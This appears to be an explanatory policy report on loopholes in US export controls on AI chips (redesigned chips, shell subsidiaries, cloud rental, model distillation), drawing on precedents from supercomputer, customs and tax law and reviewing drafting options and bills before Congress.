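The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location checks on advanced chips exported from the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, but it was still pending when Avellar and Grunewald published their study in September. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

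Other proposals would take longer to put in place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own computing securely would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to come into wide use. The paper also observes that export controls rely on governments to detect diversion through third countries but provide no means of doing so.

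### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore has brought one major case of its own. In February 2025, police raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and charged three of them with fraud, alleging that they had lied to the suppliers of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia chips. According to the House committee, the group used a shell company called Luxuriate Your Life as a false end user and diverted the servers to China. Singapore's government says it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so the fraud charges let it act without applying American law.

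Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips from the country to obtain a permit and notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. This gives Malaysian customs its own grounds for stopping a shipment. But officers still have to recognise the chips when the paperwork is false, as they did when they intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers declared as electric components.

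American investigators depend on this kind of help. In the EarthMade case, one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone to a buyer in China. Many shipments to Malaysia and Singapore have needed licences since November 2026. BIS could also make inventories and inspections a condition of those licences, though it would need enough staff to follow them up.

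## How have other laws dealt with goods and deals arranged to fit the wording?

Most US prosecutions over AI chips allege false paperwork, so they offer little guidance on how to treat companies that openly arrange a product or deal to fall outside a rule. Other laws have dealt with that problem for much longer. The supercomputer controls of the 1990s relied on a numerical limit that the government kept raising. Customs law lets officials extend some duties to goods nearly the same as those already subject to them. In tax law, courts can disregard a transaction whose only purpose is to save tax.

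### The supercomputer limit

From 1991, the Commerce Department measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula used a computer's specifications, mainly its processor's clock speed, and gave more weight to operations on longer values, as TPP does. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, explains that a higher figure meant more raw performance but didn't show how fast a computer would run a particular program.

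The government defined a supercomputer as a machine above 195 MTOPS until 1993. By January 1996, a civilian buyer in China could import a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. The limit rose to 28,000 in August 2000 and to 190,000 in January 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports seven changes and a nearly thousandfold increase overall.

Processors were improving so fast that any fixed limit would soon have covered ordinary office servers. Buyers could also get around the limit, whatever its level, because the government rated each computer as shipped. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes a computer with four processor slots that ships with only one filled. With a processor due out that autumn, it would have been rated at 6,100 MTOPS. The buyer could then have filled the other three slots and reached about 24,000 MTOPS, above the 20,000 limit that applied until August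 2000.

Clustering, or linking many ordinary computers over a network to share the work, was an even bigger problem. Experts knew of clusters rated at about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. Linking the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. One Indian facility advertised that it had developed such a system while it was on the Entity List.

Government experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security", but found that they performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built machines. The State Department thought clustering had made the controls unworkable. The Defense Department concluded in October 2001 that a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer. GAO accepted the Defense Department's view and used it to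 argue against raising the limit, since a higher limit would let China buy finished machines that it had struggled to build.

The government raised the limit anyway, predicting that ten companies would sell 190,000-MTOPS computers by early 2002. GAO found that only one did. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 percent of the US military's computing needs, so the control no longer kept much from a foreign military. By 2006 the government had replaced MTOPS with another measure, weighted teraflops, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

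The same weakness affects AI chips, because the 3A090 thresholds apply to one chip at a time. BIS began counting chips together only in November 2026, and only for rented computing power. Neither kind of hardware limit affects a finished model, which its owner can copy to other machines.

Today's controls have one advantage over the earlier controls on computers. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, treated it as a basic premise of the computer controls that the machines had features "that permit effective forms of control". Clusters undermined that premise because anyone could buy the parts. Advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories, so BIS has less reason to abandon a limit on the grounds that the hardware is available everywhere.

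### Ford's rear seats

Tariff engineering means designing a product to qualify for a lower import duty. US courts have long allowed it, and they normally classify goods by their condition on arrival.

Ford began importing Transit Connect vans from Turkey in 2009. The duty was 2.5 percent on a passenger vehicle and 25 percent on a cargo van, or $500 and $5,000 on a van worth $20,000. Ford shipped its cargo vans with rear seats and declared them as passenger vehicles. Before the vans left the port, a contractor removed and scrapped the seats, then covered the floor. Removing the seats took less than a minute. Ford had left out the headrests and some of the comfort wires to save money, since it knew the seats would not be used.

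The Court of International Trade sided with Ford in 2017 because the vans had working rear seats when they arrived. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed that decision in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019). The lower duty applied to vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", and the judges, who called the seats a "sham", held that those words required them to consider what Ford intended the vans to do.

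Ford agreed in 2024 to pay $365 million. Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024) attributes about half of that to lost duties and the rest to penalties. The settlement also covered claims that Ford had understated the value of some vans. The Justice Department's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M* notes that liability had not been established.

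Tariff engineering remained legal after the case. *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019), a customs lawyer's post on the Customs Law blog, concludes that the decision didn't change the law on it. The Federal Circuit described the passenger-vehicle heading as one of "the very limited circumstances" in which classification under a heading that names a product also depends on the product's intended use.

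The wording of an export control matters in the same way. The exemption for gaming cards depends on whether a chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters", which raises questions about purpose, as the Ford heading did. A TPP limit has no such wording. The H20 also differs from Ford's vans because its buyers can't restore the missing computing power in a few minutes at the port. The alleged trade in high-bandwidth memory packaged with a useless processor is closer to the Ford case, since the processor, like Ford's seats, would be there only to get the goods past the rule.

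The Ford ruling offers little guidance on rented chips or distilled models, because a customs court classifies physical goods, and customers who rent chips or distill models don't receive any.

### How an anti-circumvention inquiry works

Antidumping duties apply to imports that foreign companies sell at unfairly low prices, and countervailing duties offset foreign subsidies. Each order describes a product and names a country, so a manufacturer can try to avoid the duty by changing the product slightly or finishing it elsewhere. Congress responded in 1988 with 19 U.S.C. § 1677j, which lets the Commerce Department extend an order to goods outside its literal wording.

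For goods finished in a third country, the department has to find that:

- they are the same kind of goods as those under the order;
- the manufacturer made them from goods or parts from the country under the order;
- the work in the third country is "minor or insignificant";
- the parts account for a significant share of the goods' value;
- extending the order is appropriate to prevent evasion.

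To decide whether the work is minor, the department considers investment, research and development, the production process, the size of the facilities and how much value the work adds. It must also consider trade patterns, any affiliation between the companies, and whether shipments to the third country rose after the original investigation began.

*Circumvention, Evasion, and Enforcement of Antidumping and Countervailing Orders* (Dunn, Shookman and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of Al Ghurair, a company in the United Arab Emirates that coated Chinese steel against rust and sold it to the United States. Al Ghurair argued that its plant was a substantial operation. The US Commerce Department compared the coating work with the whole process of making the steel and found that the coating added relatively little. The courts upheld that method, most recently in 2023.

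A separate provision covers goods "altered in form or appearance in minor respects". The department considers the goods' physical characteristics, users' expectations, use, marketing, and the cost of the change relative to the goods' value. In the *Deacero* case, an order covered Mexican steel wire rod between 5 and 19 millimetres thick, and a producer shipped rod of 4.75 millimetres. The Federal Circuit held in 2016 that the order could still cover rod outside that range unless it expressly excluded the product.

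Most inquiries begin when an American producer asks for one, though the department can also start its own. The preliminary finding comes after 150 days and the final one after 300, with a possible extension of 65 days, according to ArentFox Schiff's *New Regulations Highlight Importance of Anti-circumvention Inquiries*. If the department preliminarily finds circumvention, customs officers stop finalising the duty on the affected imports and collect cash deposits. Dunn and colleagues report that by August 2024 the department had found circumvention in 91 of 117 determinations, including 19 of the 22 that concerned minor alterations.

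The minor-alterations test fits the H800 well, since customers bought it for the same work as the H100, but fits the H20 badly, because losing so much computing power changed what that chip was good for. Under the reasoning in *Deacero*, being just below the legal limit would not automatically be a defence for either chip's maker.

Some of the factors would still be useful for rented computing power. Officials could ask how the customer uses the chips and whether rentals rose after the controls began, but they could not apply the test for third-country assembly because there would be no assembled product. For distillation, the comparison used for Al Ghurair could even favour the distiller. The American contribution would look small if measured by cost against the developer's own pretraining, even if it supplied much of the new model's skill.

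The bigger problem is that inquiries are slow. Nvidia needed only about a month to bring out the A800, so a 300-day inquiry would have allowed months of sales. Customs law can tolerate such delays because the government can charge duties later. For example, the U.S. Court of International Trade recounts that the Commerce Department opened an inquiry in April 2022 into solar panels from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, and that the president authorised a pause in collecting duties two months later. The department found circumvention in 2023.

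The trade court ruled in 2025 that the pause on solar duties was unlawful and ordered the government to collect duties on imports whose final bill had not been settled. Bloomberg Government's *US Trade Court Rules Biden-Era Solar Tariff Moratorium Invalid* (2025) cites an estimate of $54 billion to $67 billion in duties. As of September 2026, an appeal was pending and collection was on hold, according to K&L Gates' *Retroactive Solar Duty Exposure Remains Unresolved as Federal Circuit Appeal Proceeds* (2026). The government may still collect the duties, more than four years after the inquiry began. If the goods had been AI chips, the buyers would have had four years to train models on them, and they would keep those models even if they later paid.

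### *Gregory v. Helvering* and economic substance

Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held shares worth about $133,000 in another business. If her company had given her the shares, she would have owed tax on a dividend. In September 1928 she created a new company, Averill, and had the shares transferred to it as part of a "reorganization", which the tax code exempted. Averill did no other business. She dissolved it within a week, took the shares, sold them and reported a capital gain, which was taxed less.

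Each step matched the wording of the statute, and the Board of Tax Appeals accepted the arrangement, but the Supreme Court rejected it in 1935. The Court agreed that people may lawfully reduce their taxes, but held that the arrangement was not the kind of reorganization Congress had meant, since Averill had no business purpose. Gregory owed tax as if she had received a dividend.

Later courts developed this reasoning into the economic substance doctrine, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must pass two tests:

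1. It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from the effect on federal income tax.
2. The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, again apart from that tax.

Before 2010, some courts accepted a transaction that passed only one test. Today, a taxpayer whose transaction fails pays a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the transaction wasn't adequately disclosed. Showing that a lawyer approved the plan doesn't remove the penalty.

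Critics complain that taxpayers can't tell in advance where legitimate planning ends. The 2010 law didn't settle this, because Congress left the courts to decide when the doctrine is "relevant". In a case brought by the telecoms company Liberty Global, a federal court in Colorado held in 2023 that relevance wasn't a separate question, but the Tax Court held in 2025 that it was. Defenders of the doctrine reply that some uncertainty is useful, because people can go right up to a boundary if they know exactly where it is.

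Uncertainty does more harm in export control. An exporter needs to know before shipping whether a deal is legal, and prosecutors would find it even harder to prove wilfulness if that depended on how a court later judged the deal's purpose.

The doctrine suits shell companies best. A subsidiary with no staff or customers that exists only to order chips for its parent is much like Averill, and officials could treat the parent as the buyer. The headquarters test gives the same result for Chinese-owned companies regardless of purpose, so it is cruder but easier to follow. A substance test would add more where a Chinese customer controls a buyer through contracts but owns none of its shares.

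For chips, the purpose test would catch too much, since Nvidia made all its China versions because of the controls. The first test is more useful because it depends on whether the change made a real difference, and the H20 would pass it more easily than the H800.

Long rentals would be harder to judge, and courts could reasonably disagree about them, because a customer who reserves a whole cluster for years gets most of what an owner would get but still depends on the provider.

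Looking past the form of a deal helps only when the law covers its substance, which may not be true of distillation. The Supreme Court could ignore the Averill Corporation because the deal without it was an ordinary taxable dividend. If a court ignored the false accounts and resellers in a distillation campaign, it would find a Chinese company buying answers from an American model, which export rules don't clearly restrict.

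## How could AI export rules be written around function instead of form?

Customs and tax officials can judge a deal by what it does rather than by its form, but this takes time and leaves people unsure what is legal. Most AI export controls are based on form, so whether they apply depends on an item's description, specification or location. Under a function-based rule, it would depend on the capability a deal delivers and who receives it.

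### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers make a similar distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving dangerously fast is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explained the difference by timing. Lawmakers settle what a rule means before people act, whereas a court or official settles what a standard means afterwards. A rule therefore costs more to write, but a standard costs more each time someone has to work out what it requires. In simplified form:

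Total cost = cost of writing the law + number of decisions × cost of each decision

If a precise rule costs $10 million to write and $1,000 per shipment to apply, and a standard costs $1 million to write and $20,000 per shipment to apply, the rule becomes cheaper after about 470 shipments. Precise rules therefore suit small, frequent orders, while standards suit the few very large orders for AI clusters.

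The formula doesn't account for avoidance. Nvidia knew from BIS's performance limits exactly how fast a chip for China could be. A standard such as "chips well suited to training large models" would have been harder to design around, but Nvidia would have had to guess which chips it covered.

Kaplow treated how detailed a law is as a separate question from when its content is decided. The distinction matters for the H20, which the 2023 limits did not cover because they left out memory bandwidth, not because they were precise.

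A blunt rule can also work well. The House Select Committee on the CCP points out that the countrywide ban on EUV lithography machines for China has held, and that China still can't make 5-nanometre chips at scale. Under a countrywide ban, a buyer gains nothing by changing its name or claiming to make simpler chips. This example somewhat overstates how well blunt rules work, because only one company makes EUV machines.

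### Which function?

A function-based rule needs a clear purpose, and the US government hasn't settled on one. The Institute for Security and Technology asks whether the controls should cap China's AI capability, slow its progress or merely shape how it develops.

How the threshold should be set depends on the aim of the rule. BIS's threshold for rented computing power is fixed at 12,000,000 TPP, but the TPP of some chipmakers' products has risen nearly fourfold in two years. If that continued, about 50 of the successors to today's fastest Nvidia chips would reach the threshold, compared with about 200 of the current ones. A fixed threshold makes sense if the aim is to cap what a Chinese developer can do. If the aim is to keep the United States a fixed distance ahead, the threshold should rise as American clusters grow. If the aim is to keep AI away from the Chinese military, the identity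 of the user matters more than the level of the threshold.

### Seven drafting tools

The wording in this table is illustrative. "Restricted company" means one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

| Tool | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Threshold on total capability | Nobody may supply a restricted company with more than 12,000,000 TPP without a licence, counting every chip it owns or rents. |
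| Rebuttable presumption | BIS will presume that a data centre serves restricted companies unless it identifies its large customers. |
| Wider control test | BIS will treat a company as restricted if a restricted company can direct its important decisions by any means. |
| End-use control | An exporter needs a licence for any item that it knows will help to train a large AI model for a restricted company. |
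| Look-through rule for parts | A controlled part keeps its classification inside a larger product unless the product needs it to do its main job. |
| Anti-circumvention clause | BIS may require a licence for a deal whose main purpose is to give a restricted company the capability of a controlled item. |
| Licence for access | Nobody may let a restricted company use a controlled item without a licence, wherever the item is. |

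BIS already uses some of these tools in a narrower form. The foundry rule contains a presumption, and § 744.24 combines an end-use control with a threshold on total capability.

**Total capability.** The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have capped most countries at 790 million TPP each, or about 49,900 H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for nearly all US chip industry revenue, objected that the same chips would be counted several times. If 1,000 H100 dies moved between three companies in one country on their way into servers, they could use up 47.5 million TPP of the country's cap, three times the computing power they provide. The association also warned that companies would apply early for more than they needed, and that one large cloud company could use up a country's allowance. Limiting each restricted customer instead would avoid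 most of these problems, especially if BIS counted a chip only when it reached the company that will run it.

An export rule could borrow its definition of control from US rules on foreign investment, which define it as the power to decide a company's important matters, whether through shares, board seats, contracts or informal arrangements. The Atlantic Council found a similar problem in the spyware trade, where vendors set up subsidiaries abroad to escape controls at home. It recommends regulating the whole network of subsidiaries, resellers and investors, and tracking the people who run them. Tracking people might have drawn attention to Nettrix, the server maker that former Sugon managers founded, but it could also penalise people merely for having worked at a listed company.

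**Parts.** A look-through rule could use a number to identify memory that someone has packaged with a useless processor:

Processing per unit of memory bandwidth = TPP ÷ memory bandwidth in GB/s

An H100 scores about 4.7 and an H20 about 0.6, while a package with a deliberately useless processor would score close to zero. A limit of 0.1 would separate that package from the two AI chips, though it would also cover some networking chips that use HBM and do little AI arithmetic. Smugglers could respond by using a slightly better processor, so the rule would still need a test of purpose.

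A general anti-circumvention clause would be fairer if it applied only to future deals. BIS would announce that an arrangement needed a licence from a certain date and penalise only companies that continued it without one. "Is informed" letters already do this for individual companies, but a public notice would also warn their competitors.

**Access.** The House committee suggests that BIS license cloud rental by restricting what US persons may do for providers at home and putting end-use conditions on exported chips. It also wants to treat access to "model capability" as equivalent to an export, which could cover using an American model over the internet.

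### How each tool handles the documented routes

| Tool | Redesigned chip | Split memory or dies | Subsidiary | Rental | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total capability | Yes, if weak chips count | Partly: TPP counts dies but not memory | Yes, if affiliates count together | Yes | No: it needs few chips |
| Presumption | No: the maker can prove the chip's speed | Yes: the exporter must prove the part is harmless | Yes, if the buyer must prove who owns it | Yes, if the operator must name its tenants | Partly, through identity checks |
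| Wider control test | No: the buyer is openly Chinese | Partly: it exposes front companies | Yes | Partly: it exposes who is behind a tenant | Only if access to models needs a licence |
| End-use control | If the seller knows the use | If the seller knows the use | If the seller knows the use | If the seller or operator knows the use | No: answers aren't clearly items under the EAR |
| Look-through rule | No: the chip is sold whole | Yes | No | No | No |
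| Anti-circumvention clause | H800 probably, H20 doubtful | Yes, if a part is there only to satisfy the rule | Yes, for a shell company | Uncertain: rental is a real service | No: no underlying deal clearly needs a licence |
| Licence for access | No: the buyer owns the chip | No | Partly: if its parent uses the chips | Yes | Only if it covers models |

End-use controls cover the most ways around hardware controls, but they depend on what the seller knew, which is hard to prove. A threshold on the combined capability of chips is best suited to redesigned chips, since a thousand weak chips may matter more than one strong one. Such a threshold would have restricted large H20 orders without banning the chip.

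### One project, three routes

Suppose a Shanghai developer combines three of the routes to train a model with as much computing power as DeepSeek used for V3.

1. A Japanese company buys 3,000 H100s for a data centre in Japan. The developer owns 40 percent of the company, has paid it in advance and will use all the chips.
2. The developer uses the chips over the internet for pretraining. At V3's 2.79 million chip-hours, this takes 930 hours, or about 39 days.
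3. The developer obtains 800,000 worked answers from an American model through a reseller and trains its own model on them. If this takes the 5,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3's later stages, it is finished in under two hours. The developer then downloads the weights to Shanghai.

Under the rules in force since 19 November 2026, the headquarters test probably doesn't apply to the purchase, because a 40 percent shareholder isn't clearly the ultimate parent. But Section 744.24 applies if the seller knows who will use the chips. The chips total 47.5 million TPP, about four times the threshold. No published export rule clearly covers the third step.

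A wider control test would cover the purchase, because the developer's advance payment and exclusive use give it power over the Japanese company. The seller would need a licence even if the order were for only 500 chips. A licence requirement for access would cover the second step, even if the Japanese company had bought its chips years earlier for someone else.

An anti-circumvention clause would let BIS treat the purchase and the rental as a single arrangement. But BIS would have only 39 days to notice the arrangement before pretraining finished, so requirements that apply before the chips ship are much more useful here.

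None of the hardware tools covers the third step. Blocking the purchase would still hurt the developer, which would have 800,000 answers but no new model of its own to train on them. But it could use them to improve an existing open model, as researchers did with Alibaba's Qwen.

### Why hardware definitions miss distillation

Hardware controls measure chips or computing power, but the Gemini experiment needed only seven chip-hours. Counting the chips that run the teacher model wouldn't help, because they do the same work for a distiller as for any other customer.

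Thresholds on training have the same weakness. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and V3 used about a third of that. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the UK have no independent way to check whether developers used distillation to stay below such a threshold.

Lawmakers could try adding the teacher's training to the student's total. Suppose the teacher took 10²⁶ operations to train. If the student inherited all of them, a model trained on 1,000 answers would count as a frontier model, and so might any model whose web data included text from ChatGPT. The law could instead count only a share, in proportion to how much of the student's training text came from the teacher. For a model like V3, 33 billion tokens of answers would be about 0.2 percent of the total:

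0.0022 × 10²⁶ ≈ 2.2 × 10²³ operations

That adds only about 7 percent to V3's own 3.3 × 10²⁴, so this version of the rule changes almost nothing, while the other version covers far too much.

Testing the finished model would measure its function more directly. But a test can't show how the model learned to do what it does, and by the time the model can be tested, its weights are already abroad.

The remaining option is to control who can use the teacher model. The Atlantic Council proposes that AI companies' resellers and business customers disclose their beneficial owners throughout the chain. This would be less effective against accounts with false identities, and AI companies would have to collect much more information about customers who have done nothing wrong.

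### What broader rules would cost

The foundry presumption shows how much harmless trade a broad rule can catch. In comments on the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked BIS to exempt foundries' own test chips, along with wafers that carry small prototype runs for several customers, usually a few hundred dies per design. It also objected that some packaging companies had to vouch for a finished product before receiving the die. BIS could fix many of these problems with exemptions, but each one would add detail to the rule and give companies something new to design around.

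Legal uncertainty would be worst under the anti-circumvention clause and the control test. An exporter can calculate a chip's TPP, but it can only estimate how much influence a large customer has over a supplier. BIS could reduce this uncertainty by answering questions in advance and protecting companies that rely on its answers, though it would need enough staff to reply quickly.

Rules on rental also require providers to watch their customers. Some experts consulted by the Institute for Security and Technology thought the monitoring threshold might need to be ten times lower if a customer could split a project across ten clusters. That would lower the threshold in § 744.24 to 1,200,000 TPP, or about 76 H100s, which a university laboratory might rent. Providers might also have to compare payment details and patterns of use across accounts. Other experts in the group thought a well-chosen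 threshold would still affect mainly large, expensive clusters.

Less intrusive monitoring is possible. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. Such software was 95 percent accurate in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

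Tan asks whether controls should cover all foreign customers or only Chinese ones. Covering all of them would cost cloud companies a lot of business and anger allies. If controls covered only Chinese customers, providers would still have to check every customer to find out who is Chinese.

Allies also resent rules that rank them. The chip association complained that the AI Diffusion Rule left NATO members such as Poland and Czechia out of its most trusted group. Tan warns that host countries in Southeast Asia that turn away from American chips may also abandon American technical standards.

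The industry mainly fears that customers will buy from other suppliers. US chip companies earn about 70 percent of their revenue abroad and spend about 20 percent of revenue on research, according to the association. If they kept spending the same share on research, every $1 billion in lost sales would mean about $200 million less for research. The loss is probably small for AI chips at present. The House committee points out that chips for China use the same scarce memory and packaging capacity as chips for American buyers, so a maker that loses a Chinese order can usually sell to someone else. The industry's argument will become stronger if supply catches up with demand or China has more chips to export.

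Stricter rules on one route can also push buyers towards another. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that tighter cloud controls could increase smuggling, and that easier access to H200 chips could reduce demand for rented computing power.

### What the different sides want

The chip association accepts that some controls are necessary, but wants them to be simple, coordinated with other supplier countries, and based on evidence about what foreign competitors can sell. These requests favour precise rules. A company with thousands of products has good reason to prefer a numerical limit it can check, even if products can be redesigned to avoid it.

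Supporters of wider controls think this predictability mostly helps China. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) argues that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits. The House committee wants to restrict several routes at once, which makes sense because buyers can easily switch between them.

On the other side, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) urged lawmakers in the column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to keep chip controls out of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. The Institute for Security and Technology found little sign that the H200 policy was keeping Chinese developers dependent on US technology, an outcome some opponents of controls hope for. Beijing has reportedly made some imports conditional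 on purchases of Chinese chips.

In July 2026, Beijing condemned the latest proposals as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The objection is self-interested, but function-based rules would worsen the underlying problem. The more a rule depends on who ultimately benefits from a chip, the more foreign companies have to answer to Washington about customers in their own countries.

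### Bills before Congress

The House committee has backed several bills that would change how the controls define an item or a recipient.

| Bill | Main change | Form or function? |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Licences for advanced AI chips going to countries of concern, and a temporary ban on the strongest | Mostly form: the chip's performance |
| MATCH Act | Controls on key chipmaking tools for the whole of China | Form, but too broad to avoid by changing the buyer |
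| SCALE Act | Limits on chip exports that follow China's own production | Function: what the imports would add |
| STOP Shells Act | Entity List restrictions for majority-owned subsidiaries | Form: a fixed ownership share |

The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. A ban on a class of chips needs a technical definition, so it could create a new limit that Nvidia could design chips to stay under. The committee says that a licence requirement would give the government a say over the most important sales, including sales of chips near the existing limits.

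The MATCH Act would have the US government first ask allies to adopt matching restrictions. If gaps remained, the government would fill them with US rules on foreign-made products, limits on American content or end-use controls. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could then face American restrictions that their own governments had declined to adopt.

The SCALE Act comes closest to a function-based rule, because its test is how much an American chip would add to what China can already make. But the result depends on estimates of China's chip production, which differ enormously. China would also have a reason to exaggerate its production if making more chips allowed it to import more.

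The STOP Shells Act would write the suspended Affiliates Rule's majority-ownership test into law. BIS would probably find it harder to suspend the test again during trade talks. But the test would still not cover companies controlled through contracts or minority stakes.

In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Lawmakers also moved to include the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which concerns location checks. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies had lobbied the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that the companies' profits could override national security.

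On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let three export-control bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, be added to the final defence bill. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three bills have a much better chance of becoming law as part of it than they would alone. But as of 4 December, both chambers still had to vote on the final text and the president had to sign it. The SCALE and STOP Shells Acts were not among the three bills in July, and they too will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed them.
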